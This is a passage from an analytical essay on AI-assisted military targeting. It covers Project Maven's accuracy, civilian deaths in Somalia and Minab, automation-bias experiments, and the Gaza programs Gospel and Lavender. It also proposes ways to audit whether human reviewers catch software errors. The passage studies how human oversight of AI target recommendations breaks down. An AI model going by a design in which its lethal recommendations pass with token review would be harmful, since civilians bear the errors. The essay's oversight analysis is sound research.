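The models' backers had also hoped they would distinguish men, women and children, but Microsoft, one of the suppliers, decided early on that such subclasses were too hard and settled for two labels, "people" and "vehicles". An object might cover as few as three pixels. Manson told Democracy Now! that experienced human screeners could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a basket of groceries, but the algorithms couldn't. A model that labels farmers and fighters alike as "people" could score highly and still be no help with the legal duty of distinction between civilians and combatants.

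In 2024, Bloomberg reported that analysts in the XVIII Airborne Corps identified objects correctly 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven. Much of Maven's training data showed deserts, and its rate fell below 30 per cent in snow.

These percentages don't show what kind of mistake the software made. A model could miss 40 of every 100 tanks, or it could find nearly all of them but also label many tractors as tanks. Missed tanks are the worse mistake for a commander who fears an ambush, but false labels endanger tractor drivers.

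Software that scores lower than analysts per image can still find more targets, because it can search more images. If 1,000 tanks were spread evenly through an archive and analysts had time to study a tenth of it, they would see 100 tanks and recognise 84. A model that searched the whole archive and recognised 60 per cent would find 600. This is a strong reason to use software for the search. But the model would also produce false detections from across the archive, so analysts would still need to check the results.

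The models have improved since then. Manson dates much of the progress to 2022, when US forces supplied Ukraine with "points of interest", a term for possible targets that the Ukrainians had to approve. People told her that the Americans could identify Russian mobile launchers far better than the Ukrainians could. But the two armies had very different satellites and staffs, so the comparison doesn't show how much the software contributed. Computer vision has advanced a great deal since the Bloomberg figures, and Maven may now match or beat analysts in conditions it has trained for. There appears to be no newer public comparison. Newsmax reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the Iran war.

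### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Supporters of Maven also hoped that its accuracy would protect civilians. The monitoring group Airwars used its records from Somalia to check whether it had. Shabibi (2026) published the analysis in *Maven's dawn* on 18 November, together with The Intercept. According to Manson, Maven arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle, an air base in Somalia used by US special forces. Its models had first been trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country.

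Airwars builds a record of each alleged strike from outside sources. *Appendix A* (2023), a dataset from a UCLA law institute, lists sources for Somalia that include US and Somali news media, US military statements, Amnesty International, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, Somali posts on Twitter and documents obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Each record gives a range of deaths and a grade for the strength of the evidence. One entry in Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* lists two to four civilians killed in April 2018. US Africa Command admitted the case a year later, after repeated denials. The Somalia analysis uses the lower end of such ranges for its totals.

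Shabibi compares the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the results:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths comes from the larger number of strikes. Recorded deaths per strike rose from 0.39 before Maven to 0.52 afterwards. At the old rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the larger number of strikes, and about 19 to the higher rate.

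The higher rate may be due to chance. With so few strikes, a rise from one in seven to one in five would occur about 25% of the time even if the underlying risk had stayed the same. The average number of deaths per strike is even less stable, because one bomb on a crowded house can change it for a whole year.

The bigger problem is that other things changed at nearly the same time. In March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which lifted the requirement of near certainty that no civilians would be harmed. Retired Brigadier General Donald Bolduc, who then led US special forces in Africa, told The Intercept (2019) that the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically". The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes and made more use of contractors. Amnesty counted 34 US strikes between the designation and the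 end of 2017, more than in the previous five years together, so the surge began about eight months before Maven arrived.

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate Maven's effect from that of the looser rules. The looser rules could account for the whole increase in civilian deaths. Maven may also have prevented some deaths while the looser rules caused a greater number, or it may have contributed to the increase by making more strikes feasible. A better test would compare Somalia with another campaign that had the same change of rules but no Maven, or compare strikes within Somalia that did and didn't use the software. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi accepts that this makes firm conclusions nearly impossible. The figures do support his finding that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm. The headline in The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented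 AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), is correct about the timing but could easily lead readers to infer that AI caused the rise.

The published analysis includes no Pentagon reply. A Palantir spokesperson called Maven's technology critical to protecting civilians in war, but gave no figures in the part of the reply that Bot Mutiny quotes. The military and Airwars had long disagreed about Somalia. In 2020, Africa Command told The Intercept that it was assessing Airwars' allegations and reviewing some of them again. By mid-2026, Africa Command had confirmed six civilian deaths in all its years of operations there, while Airwars estimated up to 170, according to Al Jazeera's 2026 article on a strike in Jamaame. Any study of AI and civilian harm would give very different results depending on which of these counts it used.

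Shabibi also describes a case in which better detection may have led directly to harm. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven spotted a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor, Barakat, said he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. Both friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was to treat its occupants as enemies. Without Maven, the commander might never have known they were there.

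### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the 2026 war in Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, Livingstone (2026) reports that UN and Iranian officials counted at least 168 dead, including over 100 children under 12.

Other accounts give different death tolls. Semafor reported more than 150, Marijan at least 157 and Democracy Now! more than 170, while Futurism's *The Military's AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say* gives more than 175 students and staff. The highest figure seems to date from early March, so later, more complete counts don't fully explain the differences. Futurism also describes a "double-tap", a second strike soon after the first.

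The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It had once been inside the compound, but Amnesty found from satellite images that a wall had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016. A target file that treated the school as part of the base would therefore have been about ten years out of date.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that human error probably led to the strike, citing former officials and people familiar with the campaign. They said the compound was a deliberate target, meaning staff chose it in advance, and was probably on a list that US forces had compiled over decades. Thousands of people gather intelligence for such lists, and military lawyers review them. Analysts had missed the new walls and a separate entrance, and either didn't find public information about the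 school or didn't enter it in the database. Reuters found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings.

Reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the last 24 to 48 hours. If they had seen something odd, they could have asked for a computer-vision comparison of old and new satellite images. Albergotti's sources didn't know whether anyone had asked for one. They also said the military uses AI mainly for unknown or moving targets, so it played a smaller part in targeting a fixed compound on an old list.

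These sources are mostly unnamed, and Albergotti published less than three weeks after the strike. Their account fits the satellite evidence well, but an old database entry does not rule out a role for AI. Maven may have displayed the compound, ranked it or matched it with the missile, and the pace of that first day may have left reviewers less time for each file. At the end of March, the Pentagon was investigating whether Maven had played any part, according to Democracy Now!. The public accounts from that month do not establish that it did.

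Albergotti goes further and suggests that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can take in far more information than people. Software told to compare images from 2013 and 2026 would plausibly have flagged the wall. But a platform that takes its list of military sites from the same database would have confirmed the mistake, as Maven's map did with the old depot entry in the launcher case. Whether AI would have saved the school depends on whether somebody had set it to look for changes and whether a person then read the warning.

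Minab also shows that a high accuracy rate can hide great harm. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets that day. If the school had been the only mistake, the error rate would have been less than 0.1 per cent, and at least 150 people would still have died there.

### What the public evidence supports, and the missing data

AI has a clear advantage in searching and merging large amounts of data, because people could never look at most of it. It also has an advantage in writing and comparing plans for using weapons against known targets, at least when someone has prepared the data and the problem is new to the staff. The evidence for this second advantage covers both speed and quality, but it comes only from experiments.

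In the most recent public figures, analysts did better than AI at identifying objects, but those figures are too old to show which would do better today. There is hardly any public evidence on the tasks that matter most for civilians: telling a fighter from a bystander, noticing that a building has changed its use, or estimating who is at home. Frost expects people and machines together to outperform either alone. This may well be true of planning, but nobody has published a test of it for identification under wartime conditions.

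A fair test of identification would give the same images to a model alone, to analysts alone and to analysts with the model. The organisers would need to know what each image showed, include scenes with snow, cities and decoys, and give the analysts the same time they get in war. The results should list missed targets and false identifications separately. Armed forces could run such a test without revealing any operation, and could publish the error rates without the images.

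Measuring AI's effect on civilian harm requires records of real strikes. If 20 per cent of strikes without AI harmed civilians and AI lowered this to 15 per cent, researchers would need about 900 strikes of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The Somalia analysis has 217 altogether. The Iran campaign has more than enough, but if Maven supported almost all of those strikes, there is no comparison group. Researchers would instead have to compare targets that the software found with targets that analysts found and the software only displayed. Commanders may use the two methods for different kinds of target, such as moving launchers and fixed bases, so researchers would also have to match similar cases.

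The records may not exist. Press.lv's *Проект Maven* reports that after a US strike in Iraq killed the student Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in 2024, the military could not say whether it had used AI in that strike. For every strike, a force would have to log which program first proposed the target, what each reviewer changed and what investigators later found on the ground. Aerial images are often not enough for that last entry, as with the burnt-out truck in the launcher case.

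## Whether people reviewing AI recommendations catch the errors

If software mistakes a crane for a launcher, the error does little harm as long as somebody notices before the strike. Much of the case for keeping a person in the loop depends on reviewers catching such errors. They can fail in two opposite ways. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability warrants. An officer may approve a strike because the software recommends it, even though the video shows a crane (an error of commission), or overlook a launcher because the software did not mark it (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

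During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and later an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) traces both accidents partly to failures in the software that tracks aircraft and tells friend from enemy. An error in an automated aid led to further human and machine failures, and the established practice of relying on the automatic settings made the situation worse. Coalition aircraft also far outnumbered Iraqi missiles, so even a small rate of false alarms put friendly pilots in danger.

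The crew of the Vincennes made the opposite mistake when they disregarded their computers and shot down an airliner. Always trusting the computer might have saved the airliner but wouldn't have saved the two jets, so armed forces need reviewers who can tell when the computer is wrong.

### An experiment in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aeroplane belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds for each picture.

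In most rounds, an adviser gave an opinion after participants had answered, and participants could then keep or change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in training. The advice was right or wrong at random.

People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. They were more willing to follow a human than an AI when the adviser was fully trained, but more willing to follow the AI when the adviser was still in training. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer even unfinished software to an analyst who is still learning.

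Horowitz and Kahn's main finding is that people with some background in AI were the most likely to change their answer when the adviser was an AI. They gave each person a score for AI knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the lowest scores changed their answer about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with some background and 16 per cent for those with the most. They attribute this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

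If that is right, a one-day course on AI could make reviewers more trusting instead of more careful. But these figures count every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so the 16 per cent could reflect good judgment or stubbornness. Only 25 of some 9,000 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so the sample also had few real experts. Most participants were poor at the task itself. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice.

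### The cadets at West Point

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they analysed responses to good and bad advice separately and focused on the easier rounds, in which people could check the answer against the guide.

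Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of those rounds and the public in 9.0 per cent. These rates understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it, because the AI was right in about half of the rounds. For rounds in which the AI was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

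Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups often showed algorithm aversion, with cadets rejecting correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent. These figures are probably much too high, because the count seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. The paper describes counting only rounds in which the AI contradicted that answer. But 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and 44 per cent of those rounds included AI advice. That makes about 519 rounds with advice, whether or not the AI agreed, and the paper's total is 516. The public sample matches just as closely. If so, a cadet who recognised the plane, saw that the AI agreed and kept her answer would count as rejecting correct advice.

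The difference in following wrong advice is more solid, but its cause is less clear. West Point teaches its cadets about AI and about decisions under pressure, and Kahn and colleagues think this probably helped, though they say they can't prove it. Nobody was randomly assigned to the academy. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice rounds right compared with 52 per cent for the public, and they took the survey three years later, after chatbots had become common. In the adjusted comparison, people's background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice, which counts somewhat against the idea that lessons about AI caused the difference.

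In one result that does fit what the academy tries to teach, cadets changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser had been extensively tested, but in only 4.6 per cent when it was still in training. Comparable members of the public hardly distinguished between the two. An officer who reacts like the cadets will use a model's test record if she has it, so her force should tell her how the model performed in yards like the one on her screen.

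Kahn and colleagues also cite research on the design of such software. Features that make people verify an output themselves are the most effective at reducing automation bias, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

### From a survey to a targeting cell

The survey's participants wrote down their own answer before they saw any advice, which protected them from anchoring on it. Many targeting screens don't offer that protection. In the launcher case, the analyst saw the picture, the yellow box and the label "missile launcher" at the same time. The survey may therefore understate how often reviewers follow a wrong label.

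The AI in the survey was also wrong about half the time, so an alert participant soon had mistakes to find. A reviewer in a headquarters might see one mistake in ten files, or one in several hundred. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. As software improves, its remaining errors could therefore become harder to catch. The cadets took about 12 minutes to complete the survey, which is too short to form a habit of relying on the AI.

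The analysis of errors covers only mistakes that people could have spotted. Kahn and colleagues left out the harder rounds, in which one of the three features was completely hidden and nobody could verify the answer. Many files in a targeting cell resemble those rounds. The officer couldn't have worked out whether the tarpaulin covered a launcher or a crane by looking at it longer. The survey also couldn't measure errors of omission, such as failing to notice that the flats were missing from the no-strike list.

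Other differences between the experiments and real targeting could make errors more or less common. No one dies if a survey participant is wrong, so a real reviewer may take more care, but she may also be ten hours into a shift, with a superior who wants more targets. The experiments are good evidence that people differ in how readily they follow a wrong recommendation, and that some groups resist a visible mistake quite well, but the 8 per cent is not an estimate of how often targeting officers would approve a wrong strike.

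### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The most detailed accounts of reviewers at work in a war come from Gaza. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the Israeli military used two programs in particular, the Gospel, which proposes buildings and other sites as targets, and Lavender, which proposes people. By mid-December Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The military credited the Gospel with identifying fighters and equipment rapidly while reducing civilian casualties. According to the Washington Post, Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day.

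Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation based on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. According to them, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its selections by hand and judged 90 per cent correct. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the raw intelligence.

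One senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked only that it was a man, because the armed wing of Hamas has no women. A commander still had to consider the expected civilian harm, but B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

His check could catch only one kind of error. B. said the most common mistake happened when a militant had given his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man. All of them would pass the check because they were male. B. could have paid full attention for his 20 seconds and still missed most of the software's mistakes.

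If one in ten of 37,000 people was listed wrongly, that makes 3,700 people, but both numbers are uncertain. A sample of 300 would put the true error rate within about three or four percentage points of the sample's rate, so chance is a smaller problem than the officers' changes to the score limit. B. said that on days without enough targets, they attacked people with lower scores, and the list then included police and civil defence workers. The share of errors was probably higher on those days than in the sample.

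The definition of a correct result was also loose. One source who had worked with the data team said the training data for "Hamas operative" included civil defence workers. The software could therefore select a civilian who matched its training examples. But not everyone on the list was attacked, so 3,700 is not an estimate of people killed by mistake.

### The Israeli military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian. It said it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said it does not contain a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack. According to the IDF, its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions, and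 its procedures call for an individual assessment of the military advantage and the expected civilian harm.

Both accounts could be accurate, because much of this reply describes rules, whereas the officers described practice. An overworked unit can skip an independent examination that a directive requires. The denial that any software predicts who is a militant is harder to accept. Three people familiar with Lavender told the Washington Post that it scores how likely a person is to belong to a militant group. In a 2023 lecture obtained by +972 Magazine, an Israeli commander described a system that ranks people by their similarity to known militants, and said his staff set the threshold. He also stressed that humans make the decisions.

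The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people for an investigation in late 2024 and found more variation among reviewers, with analysts taking between three minutes and five hours to vet a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender. Before the war, a Lavender prediction had to be confirmed by two pieces of human intelligence. Two people said this fell to one when the war began. A soldier said some poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people without confirming the predictions, and another person said that at times the only requirement was that the target was male.

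Kahn and colleagues read too much into the Washington Post's reporting when they cite it to argue that early accounts of reviewers having only seconds per target were probably incorrect. Three minutes is nine times as long as 20 seconds, but a unit that checks only whether a target is male hardly needs three minutes. The most likely explanation is that practice differed between units and weeks, and that B. described one of the worst periods. Accounts from six officers are not enough to establish how common such brief reviews were.

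Almost all of this evidence, including the reports of audits, is testimony, and most of it is anonymous. The 90 per cent figure comes from the army's own check, which the public knows about only through the officers. Former officials told the Washington Post that one internal audit found language software did worse than a human officer would have, and that another found some systems misunderstood Arabic slang. No outside body has published an audit of how many errors the reviewers caught.

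The IDF told the Washington Post that its tools had made the process more accurate and minimised civilian harm, and that an officer must sign off on every recommendation. It has released no data that would let others test the claims about accuracy and civilian harm. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* records that the military had not answered the organisation's detailed questions from May 2024. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that nobody can fully judge the reports unless the IDF opens its systems to inspection.

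### Bias or instructions

If the officers' account is right, automation bias explains only part of what happened. B. said he processed dozens of targets a day. At 20 seconds each, 70 targets take 23 minutes, so he had time for a longer check unless he had a lot of other work. He spent 20 seconds because his superiors asked for nothing more. Another officer defended this, saying that a junior militant isn't worth the manpower and that in war one has to accept the software's margin of error.

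A reviewer who knows that one in ten recommendations may be wrong, and approves them because his orders accept that rate, isn't overestimating the machine. Kahn and colleagues similarly think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. Training reviewers to be more sceptical would change little in such a unit, so commanders would have to demand more evidence to reduce the errors.

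B. also said he had more faith in a statistical method than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, because the machine "did it coldly". This resembles Arkin's argument about fear and anger. Lavender may even have made fewer mistakes than grieving analysts would have. But nobody has published an error rate for the older process, in which officers confirmed a person's rank, home and whereabouts before they approved an attack. Without one, we can't tell from the 90 per cent figure whether the software was an improvement.

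Katrina Manson told GZERO Media about a US Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of Maven at first but came round to it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why the software had flagged them. This is a second-hand account of one man's experience, and later reviewers may have rejected some of the possible targets he accepted. His change of mind could show automation bias or a fair response to software that had been right many times, and we can't tell which from how often he clicked "accept".

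### The time it takes to check 1,500 targets

Colonel Jeffrey Pickler, who commands a US Army task force in Europe, expects that a war there could require his side to process more than 1,500 targets a day, which he called "beyond the human scope", according to Army Times' *US Army leaders say future European fight could mean 1,500 targets daily* (2026). Whether he is right depends on how much of the work he means. The table shows what different amounts of time per target would require.

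| Time per target | Hours of work a day | People on 12-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds, as B. described | 8.3 | 1 |
| 3 minutes, the shortest vetting the Washington Post reports | 75 | 7 |
| 10 minutes | 250 | 21 |
| 4 hours, the time to prepare a file by hand in the launcher case | 6,000 | 500 |

Finding and preparing 1,500 targets by hand would take 500 people in this example, which is a strong reason to use software for it. Checking each finished file for ten minutes would take only 21 people. A headquarters that expects to fire at 1,500 targets a day will have far more staff than that, so limiting each check to 20 seconds saves very little staff time.

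The real number would be higher than 21. Nobody can concentrate for 12 hours without a break, and if each person reviewed files for nine of those hours, the force would need 28 people. Files also don't arrive evenly. If half came in during a six-hour attack, about 21 reviewers would have to work at the same time, instead of ten or eleven. Some files would need an hour, and others would need a drone that isn't available. Even if all this tripled the number, it would still be about 60 people.

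Reviewers need to know the job, and an army can't train them in a week. This supports Pickler's view better than the number of targets does. But it is a reason to train more reviewers before a war, and it doesn't show that people can't check so many files.

### How many errors get through

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets, 10 per cent of them wrong, and reviewers catch half of the errors. Then 50 wrong targets get through. If the software nominates 5,000 targets with the same error rate, and the reviewers have to hurry and catch only a fifth of the 500 errors, 400 get through. These numbers are invented, and no published study gives real ones for a targeting cell.

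The number of wrong targets that pass review has grown eightfold, from 50 to 400, although the software is no worse. If the reviewers had still caught half of the 500 errors, 250 would have passed. So 200 of the additional 350 come from the larger number of nominations, and 150 from rushed review. More reviewers could prevent those 150. To prevent the other 200 as well, they would have to catch 450 of the 500 errors, or the software would have to improve.

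If reviewers catch a fifth of the errors, the software's error rate would have to fall from 10 per cent to 1.25 per cent to bring the number of wrong targets back to 50. If they trusted the improved software more and caught only a tenth, the rate would have to fall to about 1.1 per cent. The example leaves out sound nominations that reviewers reject by mistake. These mistakes lose the force a target but harm no civilians directly.

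### What a low rejection rate can show

Logs can show the same rejection rate whether the software makes few mistakes or makes many that reviewers miss. Suppose, again with invented figures, that two headquarters each receive 1,000 nominations and reject ten. In the first, the software made ten mistakes and the reviewers found them all. In the second, it made 100 and the reviewers found ten, so they approved 90 wrong targets.

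A high rate of agreement is just as hard to interpret. Dagens reports that US Army officials at the briefing where Pickler spoke said they wanted the AI's assessments to match human analysts' in as much as 90 to 95 per cent of cases. The rate of agreement would rise if the software improved, but it would also rise if analysts stopped disagreeing with it. If their superiors treated the figure as a target, an analyst who often objected would seem like an obstacle to meeting it.

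The force can tell the two headquarters apart by planting false nominations, which work like the randomly wrong advice in the survey experiments. Reviewers in the first headquarters would reject nearly all of them, and those in the second about a tenth. The force should also include nominations it knows are sound, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

The result also helps to estimate the software's error rate. If reviewers reject hardly any sound nominations, the share they reject equals the software's error rate multiplied by the share of errors they catch. In the second headquarters they reject 1 per cent and catch a tenth of errors, so the software is wrong about 10 per cent of the time. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. If the planted files show obvious farm tractors and the real errors are cranes under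 tarpaulins, the test will overstate both the share of errors reviewers catch and the accuracy of the software.

A second team can check the estimate by reviewing a random sample of approved nominations, spending hours on each and without seeing the software's label. In the second headquarters, the team would find that about 18 of every 200 approved targets were wrong. The Israeli army's hand check of Lavender was similar, but it tested the software's selections before the army relaxed the review. It could measure how often the software was wrong, but not whether reviewers like B. would notice the errors.

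But the second team works from the same pictures, radio records and databases as the first, so it will miss any error that these sources don't reveal. The people who approved the target learn of such errors only when somebody visits the site afterwards and reports back to them.
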